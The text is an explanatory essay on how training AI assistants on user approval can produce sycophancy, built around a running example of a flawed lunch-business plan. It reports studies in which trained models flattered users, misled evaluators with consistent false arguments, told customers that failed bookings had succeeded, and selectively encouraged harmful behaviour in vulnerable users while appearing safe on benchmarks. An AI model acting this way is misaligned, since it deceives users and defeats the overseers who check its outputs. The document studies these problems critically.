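An assistant also affects people who aren't using it, so someone has to decide how their interests count. The traditional answer relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences fit a utility function, that everyone has the same beliefs, that the AI system also maximises expected utility, and that it prefers whatever everybody prefers. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

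U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and choosing them means comparing one person's gain with another's loss. It also assumes that everyone can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object on practical grounds that the calculation would be too large to carry out, that no company or government has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and that such a planner would concentrate enormous power.

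They illustrate the difference with copyrighted stories. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write such stories, most will say yes, and adding up the answers favours building it. But the question was about enjoyment, so the answers don't show what the users would think once they had considered the writers. A fairer procedure might give the copyright holders a veto. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate norms for each kind of system, and each party to receive a justification it could not reasonably reject. Philosophers call this approach contractualism.

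They acknowledge that they cover a lot of ground with brief arguments and don't claim to have proved any single thesis. There is some evidence that the position they attack is held by many researchers. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't identify whose values they meant.

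The second figure is less surprising given how the sample was chosen. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, including those on the backflip and on InstructGPT, and collected others that cited them. Papers that cite work on learning preferences are likely to treat values as preferences. Pairs of readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. After a correction for chance, agreement on whether a paper defined values was just 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So the review is good evidence about research that trains models on human choices, but weaker evidence about the rest of the field.

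### The same request in different roles

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can't discuss their personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, use this exchange to show how much the assessment of a chatbot's answer depends on its role. The answer looks like a malfunction if the chatbot screens people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible boundary if the chatbot is a maths tutor or a financial adviser.

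On this account, such judgements depend on what people expect a relationship to provide. A relationship may involve care (meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment), transaction (exchanging benefits fairly), hierarchy or mating. Friends owe each other care and usually avoid tracking who owes what, while a customer and a seller are expected to track it. In a US sample, the norms people attached to different relationships predicted their moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

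By this reasoning, an AI companion that gave the tutor's answer would fail badly, because people go to a companion for care. A companion might respond to the lunch plan by admiring the woman's courage before mentioning any numbers. An adviser could be kind too, but couldn't leave the numbers out. But roles don't settle everything. A maths tutor shouldn't just change the subject if a pupil seems to be in danger, and human teachers have duties to such pupils that have nothing to do with maths.

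Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes the norms people hold and doesn't show that those norms are right. The claim that an AI adviser ought to do what people expect of advisers therefore needs a further argument. That argument is easy to make for honest appraisal, since clients can't check most of what an adviser tells them and would have little use for one who said whatever they hoped to hear.

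### What is good for the user

Role norms are different from the user's wellbeing. An accountant who explains the loss clearly has done her job well, even if her client is miserable for a year. Similarly, an assistant does its job badly by praising the woman's plan, even if she is full of confidence and happens to meet a courier who will deliver for almost nothing. A role also limits what an adviser has to look after, so the accountant is responsible for the figures but not for her client's marriage.

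In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of what is good for someone into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

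On all of these theories, the praise for the lunch plan is bad for the woman, because it leads to a failed business that she neither wants nor enjoys. The theories differ when the flattery has no bad consequences. Imagine a retired man who shows his poems only to an assistant, which tells him that they are superb. The poems are dull, but he never finds out, and he dies happy. A hedonist would find little wrong with this. For a desire theorist, it depends on whether he wanted to write good poems or only to feel that he had. On most objective lists, he missed something of value, because he was wrong about something he cared about.

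Developers can't wait for philosophers to settle what makes a good life, but they can use role norms instead. For example, poetry teachers who disagree about the good life can still agree that a pupil who asks for an honest opinion should get one.

### When the assistant changes the user

The discussion so far has treated the user's interests as fixed. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a long relationship with an AI system can change what a person wants and how they judge what they get. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. They expect this influence to grow as assistants remember more about each user and do more tasks for them, because people will then be more likely to feel that they have a relationship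 with a particular assistant and couldn't easily replace it.

The problem with using approval as the standard is that an assistant can change what its user approves of. Suppose the woman comes back every day for a year, and the assistant praises her menus, her logo and her letters to suppliers. By the end of the year she expects praise and finds an honest appraisal rude, and her ratings may well have risen throughout. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction would not fix this by itself, because the assistant has spent the year influencing what satisfies her.

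Kirk and colleagues call the worst version social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system raises its score in a way its makers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more to clean up. In the social version, the system uses social and emotional cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions, which earns it higher ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the company or the user intending it.

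Kirk and colleagues look for a firmer standard in a psychological theory on which people need competence, autonomy and relatedness. Each need raises a dilemma:

- **Competence:** an assistant that does a task at once gives the user a quick success, but struggling with it might have taught them more.
- **Autonomy:** an assistant can help someone choose among too many options, but the choice should still be the person's own.
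- **Relatedness:** a companion can ease loneliness, but it may also make human friends, who are sometimes busy or cross, seem like too much trouble.

This gives a developer something to check besides approval. But it gives no measure of how much present discomfort a future skill is worth, and Kirk and colleagues admit that nobody has a reliable way to separate legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. Their case is also mostly conceptual. Much of the research they draw on observed people in single sessions, so it can't show how a year of conversations affects them.

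### Patients and students

Hospitals and universities have collected clients' ratings for decades, so researchers can compare the ratings with what the clients needed. Joshua Fenton and colleagues did this for patients in *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), using a national US survey of about 52,000 adults. They recorded people's satisfaction with their doctors in one year and their use of health care in the next, and tracked deaths among a subset of about 36,000. The most satisfied quarter were less likely than the least satisfied to visit an emergency department. But they had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, their care cost about 9% more, and their risk of death during the follow-up was 26% higher, with a confidence interval of 5% to 53%.

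One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Another is that seriously ill people see their doctors more often, come to appreciate them, and then die of their illnesses. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, income, insurance, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care, but a survey can't record everything about how ill someone is.

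Later studies give mixed evidence on whether serious illness raises satisfaction. At one large city hospital, *Data-Driven Identification of Risk Factors of Patient Satisfaction* found higher satisfaction among patients with tumours, pneumonia or diabetes, which fits the idea that some serious illnesses raise ratings. However, only about a third of patients had answered the survey, and several other diagnoses were associated with lower ratings. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used 2010 and 2011 data on 10,157 adults from the same national survey that Fenton's team had used. It found that healthier people were *more* satisfied, which should have made satisfied patients look safer than they were. It also found that satisfaction rose with spending.

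Comparisons between hospitals give more support to ratings. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, the US Medicare programme spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, mainly because of lower costs after discharge and fewer readmissions. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, reports that patients who were happier with their inpatient care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. This makes sense, because patients can tell whether a nurse explained how to look after a wound, but usually can't tell whether a scan was necessary. The finding about deaths is too uncertain to show that pleasing patients raises their risk of death, but the medical evidence does suggest that ratings are most useful for things patients can observe.

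The evidence from teaching is stronger because one university, the US Air Force Academy, assigned students to teachers at random. Scott Carrell and James West used its records on more than 10,000 students in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010). Cadets must take a common set of courses, including follow-on courses, and students in different sections of a course follow the same syllabus and sit the same exam. Carrell and West could therefore measure how each first-term calculus teacher's students did in that course's exam and then in later courses with other teachers.

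Teachers whose students did better than expected in the first exam tended to get better ratings, but on average their students did worse in later courses. Less experienced teachers were better at raising marks in the first exam, while more experienced teachers were better at preparing students for later courses. Carrell and West suggest that some teachers concentrate on what the exam will cover, while others teach the subject more deeply. Students were assigned to teachers at random, so the results can't be explained by popular teachers attracting weaker students. The effects were modest, though, and the study took place at an air force academy, which isn't a typical university.

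Most other studies compare ratings with results on the same course's final exam. In 1981 the educational researcher Peter Cohen combined many of these studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between a section's ratings and its marks, which many universities took as proof that ratings measure teaching. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Bob Uttl and colleagues re-examined this evidence and found that the high correlations came from studies with few sections, while large studies found little or no correlation. This pattern is common when small studies get published only if their results are striking. After updating the collection and adjusting for this, they found no significant relation between ratings and learning.

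Uttl found no relation, while Carrell and West found a positive relation that later reverses. Students can still judge some things, such as whether a lecturer turned up, spoke clearly and was polite. But a student can't judge how well a calculus course prepared her for the next course without already knowing what the next course requires. Similarly, the woman with the lunch plan couldn't have rated the reply accurately without noticing the costs it missed.

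### Unsettled roles and self-serving norms

A critic can reply that medicine and teaching have had centuries to work out their norms, while nobody has agreed what an AI assistant's role is. The same assistant may act as an accountant, a translator and a confidant within ten minutes. It also lacks features that shaped the human roles, such as getting tired. A friend's patience means something partly because friends get tired and have other things to do. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody knows how far the old norms will apply to AI assistants, but point out that human roles change too. Over recent decades, doctors have moved from deciding for patients towards deciding with them.

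The objection is weak when a user asks for a familiar kind of work. The woman asked whether her plan was sound, and people already know what a competent answer involves. The objection is much stronger for AI companions, because the closest human role is that of a friend, and the differences between the AI and its human counterpart matter most there.

The people affected by an assistant may never agree on its norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use norms that people *would* agree to, and that different groups can have different assistants where an assistant hardly affects outsiders. They also think that people will agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. This last point is persuasive, but the appeal to hypothetical agreement is less so. Someone has to work out what people would agree to, and a company that does this for itself may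 conclude that they would agree to its existing product. Who should do it instead is a question for law and politics as much as for philosophy.

Professions have also used their norms to protect themselves. The code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers once barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that the rule unlawfully restrained competition. An AI company could misuse a role norm in a similar way. "Please consult a professional" is sometimes good advice, but it can also protect the company from blame without helping the user.

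The company's interests are a special problem because the company sets the AI's role. Earp and colleagues compare an AI system with a nanny, whose relationship with a child depends on a contract with the parents. The parents normally care about the child for its own sake and would prepare it for the nanny's departure. A company has no such built-in concern for its users, and it can change the role suddenly. When the makers of the companion app Replika stopped it from responding to sexual advances, some users were distressed. The contractualist remedy for self-serving norms is to require a justification that clients as well as practitioners could accept. This requirement doesn't rule out self-serving norms, but it gives clients grounds to complain about them.

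### Considered preferences

A preference theorist could accept nearly everything in this section but deny that it goes beyond preferences. The woman clicked the thumbs-up because she didn't know about the loss. Her considered preference, the one she would have after reflecting on the relevant facts, was for the truth. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi similarly distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest possible care. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. On this theory, patients don't want needless scans, students want to pass the next course, and a good role norm just summarises what most clients would want if they understood their situation.

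Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution because some changes in what people want don't come from learning or reasoning, so neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. If the woman has spent a year getting used to praise, more facts about delivery costs may not settle whether her new taste for it should count. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes models of value that would separate enduring values from fleeting preferences, but a developer would still have to decide which of her tastes are enduring.

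The preference theorist can answer that the critics face the same difficulty. The critics want norms that people would endorse on fair terms, and such an endorsement looks very much like a considered preference about norms. The two camps are closer than they sound. Both regard the thumbs-up as a proxy, and both say that the reply to the lunch plan failed. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether it is easier to find out what each user would want on reflection, which takes methods that developers are still working out, or what a good adviser does.

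Considered preferences and role norms can still support different responses to a user who has all the facts. Suppose the woman knows that she will lose 70p on every lunch, has thought hard about it, and wants the assistant to tell her that the plan is sound because she enjoys hearing it. If only her considered preferences count, the assistant should tell her that it is. Role norms could allow the assistant to encourage her as a friend might, but not to present the encouragement as an appraisal, particularly if she means to show it to her bank.

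## Does training on approval make behaviour worse?

If the thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, then it will sometimes be wrong. These errors would do limited harm if companies only monitored the ratings, but developers also train models to earn more thumbs-ups. Training favours replies that score highly, and a proxy that is roughly accurate for ordinary replies can be badly wrong about the highest-scoring ones.

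### Why people approve of bad replies

The woman may have clicked the thumbs-up for at least three reasons. She may have made a mistake by forgetting the delivery charge, which was in her own document. She may have half known that the figures were shaky and enjoyed hearing that the plan was good. Or she may have been unable to see the information she needed to judge the answer. This last explanation would apply if the assistant had falsely claimed to have checked the courier's current prices, but it doesn't apply to the lunch plan.

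*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a clear case in which users could approve of a false answer because they couldn't see the evidence against it. Simulated customers asked an assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that only the assistant received, so a customer who read that the flight was booked had no reason to complain. Even an experienced travel agent would have approved of the answer, because detecting the error required information the customer didn't have.

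More careful raters would make fewer mistakes, and raters with no stake in the plan would have less reason to enjoy the praise, but neither group could judge a booking it can't see. The rater's own state may also affect the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in that state as a source of bias separate from the wish to hear agreement, with a different trigger.

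It is often hard to tell from the data why someone approved of a reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a rater may favour an agreeable reply because it feels supportive, or because she shares the user's false belief and thinks the reply is true. The researchers conjecture that training produces more flattery when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. They didn't test this, but if they are right, training on thumbs-up ratings would encourage flattery, because the rater is always the person who asked the question.

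### How a 60/40 split becomes 98%

Suppose again that 60 people out of 100 prefer the reply that praises the lunch plan. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives praise a reward ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the reward for pointing out the missing costs. Developers train the model to earn more reward, but they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the replies from drifting into nonsense. Training then tries to maximise

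average reward − τ × divergence

where τ is the strength of the penalty. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model has moved. For each reply, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average over the replies that the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

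old probability × exp(reward / τ)

For two replies, training therefore multiplies the odds of the flattering one by exp(reward gap / τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the gap is ln 1.5 and τ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that praised the plan half the time before training would praise it about 98% of the time afterward.

| Strength of the penalty | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering replies, from an even start |
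|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the model's answers split in the same proportion as the raters' preferences. With a weaker penalty, the model gives the majority's preferred answer much more often than that, even though 40 of the 100 raters still want to hear about the costs.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it flattered only 5% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 75%. If it flattered one time in a thousand, training would raise that to about 5%, and a model that never flattered would never start, because 58 times zero is zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude more generally that the training barely increases flattery in a model whose answer stays the same whatever the user believes.

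The same arithmetic favours honesty when most raters prefer it. If 60 of the 100 had preferred to hear about the costs, training would have cut flattery from half of the replies to under 2%. Training can also reduce flattery when a majority prefers it in most comparisons. Suppose the praise beats nine dull corrections by 60 to 40 each, but loses by 98 to 2 to a tenth correction that explains the problem kindly and suggests a price. The one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so the corrections have the higher average reward and training reduces flattery.

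Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreement had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

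The reward models therefore favoured correction on most of the questions. Yet after full reinforcement learning, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often across the whole set than it had before. This can happen because the outcome depends on the starting model and the size of each reward gap, as well as on how many questions lean each way. The mathematics also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

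### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted this effect as a curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to know the true quality of a vast number of replies, which would have cost far too much to get from people, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected or trained for replies that a small model scored highly and checked how the large one scored them.

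The simplest way to do this is best-of-*n* sampling. A model writes *n* replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The larger *n* is, the harder the selection pushes. Gao and colleagues measured the push by *d*, the square root of the divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-*n* is

d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

They found that true quality, measured from the starting model's average, followed

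true quality = d(a − bd)

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the small reward model. The *a* describes the early gain and the *b* describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5. At d = 10 the gain has gone and the replies are no better than those of the starting model.

| Replies to choose from | d | True quality |
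|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

With these values, a developer using best-of-*n* would never reach the peak, because that would take 200 billion appraisals of a lunch plan. With *b* at 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, after only about 150 replies. Gao and colleagues found that *b* fell steadily as the small reward models got bigger, so a model that imitates the raters better can be optimised against harder before the peak. They fitted the curve to data with up to 1,000 replies, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000.

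Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, and its curve had a slightly different formula, d(a − b log d). A penalty for moving away from the starting model acted much like stopping training early. It didn't improve true quality at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They interpret the curve with the help of David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who had described four ways for a measure to fail as a target:

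- **Regressional:** the score is quality plus noise, so the top scorer is partly just lucky. If quality and noise vary equally, a reply that scores two points above average will typically be only one point better.
- **Extremal:** a link between score and quality holds in the ordinary range and breaks outside it. Longer appraisals may be better up to a page or two, but not up to fifty.
- **Causal:** something else causes both the score and the quality. Well-informed replies tend to be long, but padding a reply doesn't make it better informed.
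- **Adversarial:** the system that the score is supposed to measure manipulates the score.

Noise alone makes quality improve more slowly than the scores suggest but, under the usual assumptions, never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures. They thought their GPT-3-generation models were too weak for adversarial failures.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Researchers are still refining the formulas. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the effect of training on more comparisons.

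This curve describes only part of the problem with flattery. Gao and colleagues' experiment treated the large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality, and quality fell because the small models imitated the large one imperfectly. If the large model had given flattery high scores, the researchers would have counted flattery as a gain in quality. A model that perfectly predicted the ratings of the 100 people who read the two appraisals of the lunch plan would still score the praise higher. Researchers therefore need to measure two gaps, one between the reward model and the raters and one between the raters and the truth, and they need real people to study the second.

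### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted about 71.3% of choices correctly in comparisons it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data scored about 72%, so the features captured most of what a reward model could learn.

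Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted a win. The effect of any one feature was small, at most about six percentage points, but training could amplify it. With a penalty of strength 0.1, a 56/44 preference between two responses would lead a model that started out equally likely to give either one to give the preferred response about 92% of the time.

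However, the same data also show a preference for truthful replies. A reply that agrees with a false belief gains some approval for agreeing and loses some for being false, and the two effects may cancel out. This is a good reason to doubt that people just want to hear that they are right.

The data also can't show why people preferred agreement. As Williams and colleagues note, the people who rated these conversations were the ones who had taken part in them. They may have enjoyed being agreed with, or they may have believed the mistaken claims, since they had made them themselves.

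In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies endorsing each one, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers who had not asked the question and couldn't look anything up then chose between this reply and one that corrected the misconception and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Since the workers had no flattery to enjoy, their wrong choices look like plain mistakes.

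The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. These falsehoods were the most persuasive of thousands, so ordinary conversations will rarely contain anything as persuasive. However, training also searches through many replies and reinforces those that score well.

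### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far raters' judgements differed from the correct answers before and after the models were trained. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained a model for each task with ordinary reinforcement learning and did nothing to encourage deception. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, and tried both. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a trial had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

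Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model they were judging.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
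| Reading, Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. The figures for wrong answers cover only the questions that both versions got wrong, so the comparison is fair. On the reading task, people accepted more than half of the trained model's wrong answers, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators were still careful. On the programs, they spent slightly longer than before, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's wrong answers had become harder to detect. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and supported by selective quotations or invented statistics. Its programs also became harder to read, so the student evaluators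 relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one case, the evaluator accepted a program from the trained model that passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

The evaluators had no beliefs for the model to flatter, so a wish to hear agreement can't explain these results. They come from evaluators' mistakes and the difficulty of spotting what matters in a few minutes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of approval, the models became more correct and misled people far less often, so the problem was the training signal rather than reinforcement learning itself.

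The models were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters, and more time or better tools might have helped the evaluators. The researchers also built the programming reward themselves to imitate human checking. It agreed with the students' judgements almost as well as the students agreed with one another, but a company that can run a full set of tests has no reason to reward a program for passing only two. The results apply most directly to work that can't be checked automatically, which includes most advice.

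### Bad behaviour for the few

Unlike hired evaluators, real users tell the assistant about themselves. Williams and colleagues studied what a model would do with that information. Because deploying a possibly harmful model to real people would have been expensive and hard to justify, they had language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this feedback in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions.

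When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds, although its developers had trained it to be safe. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. It asked some customers whether they really wanted to travel in that weather, which also avoided a complaint.

In the more worrying version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the users were easy to win over. Their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes described people who made their own decisions. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else sound advice. It still identified the 2% when the notes didn't mention gullibility. This policy earns the most reward because most users reward sound advice and only the 2% reward encouragement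 of harmful behaviour.

A company that looked only at averages would probably miss this behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before that training. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

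The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning in the therapy setting. The model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. A developer checking this reasoning for an intention to harm would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

These results show how training responds to a certain kind of feedback, but not how often people give it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, and they call one of the four settings unrealistic. But the argument needs only a small minority of such users, and it is easy to believe that 2% of people sometimes thank an assistant for encouragement they would be better without. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviour.

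### Worse than what?

Training on approval could make a model behave worse than it did before, or only worse than it would have if trained on a better signal. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude write up to 32 replies to each question and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. This reduced two forms of sycophancy, changing a factual answer to suit the user and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the selected replies were consistently less sycophantic when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored, so the original reductions were smaller than they could have been.

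Reinforcement learning with the same reward model gave a different result. As Claude 2 was trained, it repeated users' mistakes more often and more often changed its feedback according to whether the user liked the text. The same signal can therefore reduce a behaviour with one method and increase it with another, and Sharma and colleagues leave the reason open. Consistent with these mixed results, Papadatos and Freedman found that choosing responses with one reward model lowered sycophancy, even without a penalty.

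Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, and concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning on example conversations probably contribute. Reinforcement learning at least failed to remove the sycophancy, though it should have done so if the reward model strongly penalised sycophantic responses.

Developers can produce sycophancy even by training for a quality that sounds harmless. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models became substantially more sycophantic when trained to be warm and empathetic, and that the effect was larger when users expressed vulnerability. This summary of the study comes from *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with it. A company might well write warmth into its specification, and replacing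 users' clicks with a grader that checks for warmth could then bring the flattery back.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term signals of preference, an explanation that Shapira and colleagues consider consistent with their theory. This is only one case, and outsiders can't rerun the training with those signals weighted differently. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving a less embarrassing explanation, which makes this one somewhat more credible.

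### What counts as sycophancy

The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers count. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and sorted the behaviour by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. Many papers cover more than one type.

| What the model defers to | Papers on open deference | Papers on deference by tone, framing or omission |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that someone can check | 44 | 11 |
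| An opinion or preference | 30 | 16 |
| The user's ability, character or work | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

By far the most studied behaviour is a model giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The reply to the lunch plan praised the woman's work and passed over a mistake in her figures, and far fewer papers study either behaviour. Shapira and colleagues' 30–40% figure, for example, comes from factual questions that contain a wrong answer, so it gives little evidence of how a reward model would score praise for somebody's business.

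Different definitions of sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when someone disputes its facts, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures whether a model validates people and accepts their account of events when they ask for personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. Both tests may be accurate, because a model can show one of these behaviours without the other. Other work that Ye and colleagues cite found that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken one without changing the other.

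Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem and 88.7% that training on human preferences is its main cause. The second figure is a fair summary of expert opinion, but it isn't independent evidence, because nearly half of the respondents had written papers in the review. They agreed much less when they rated 24 behaviours. Individual agreement was 0.18, where 1 would mean that any two experts gave the same ratings. Most counted unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but a deferential tone got a rating close to neutral.

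Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because leaving out a criticism may be cowardly in an accountant but kind in a friend, and a description of the behaviour alone doesn't mention the role. But the disagreement makes companies' claims of progress hard to interpret. OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, and ELEPHANT still found plenty of it in personal advice. In April 2026 Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It also said that training on artificial examples had roughly halved the rate for relationships in two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. This is encouraging and suggests that sycophancy is not an unavoidable result of training on what people like. But the company measured its own models by its own definition, and Ye and colleagues say independent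 researchers still need to check whether sycophancy has fallen, and which kind.

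## What happens to people who use assistants that please them

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024, and people liked it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that this was partly because OpenAI had trained the model heavily on users' preferences. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies and asked which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization". Early versions that had gone through a lot of this training did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, so the gain was mostly in how people responded to the model. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was popular.

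### The update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, into one update. OpenAI says that one change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal, while others involved memory and fresher data. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

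The checks before release didn't catch the problem. Fixed tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it, and nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to a few testers' unease, and released the model.

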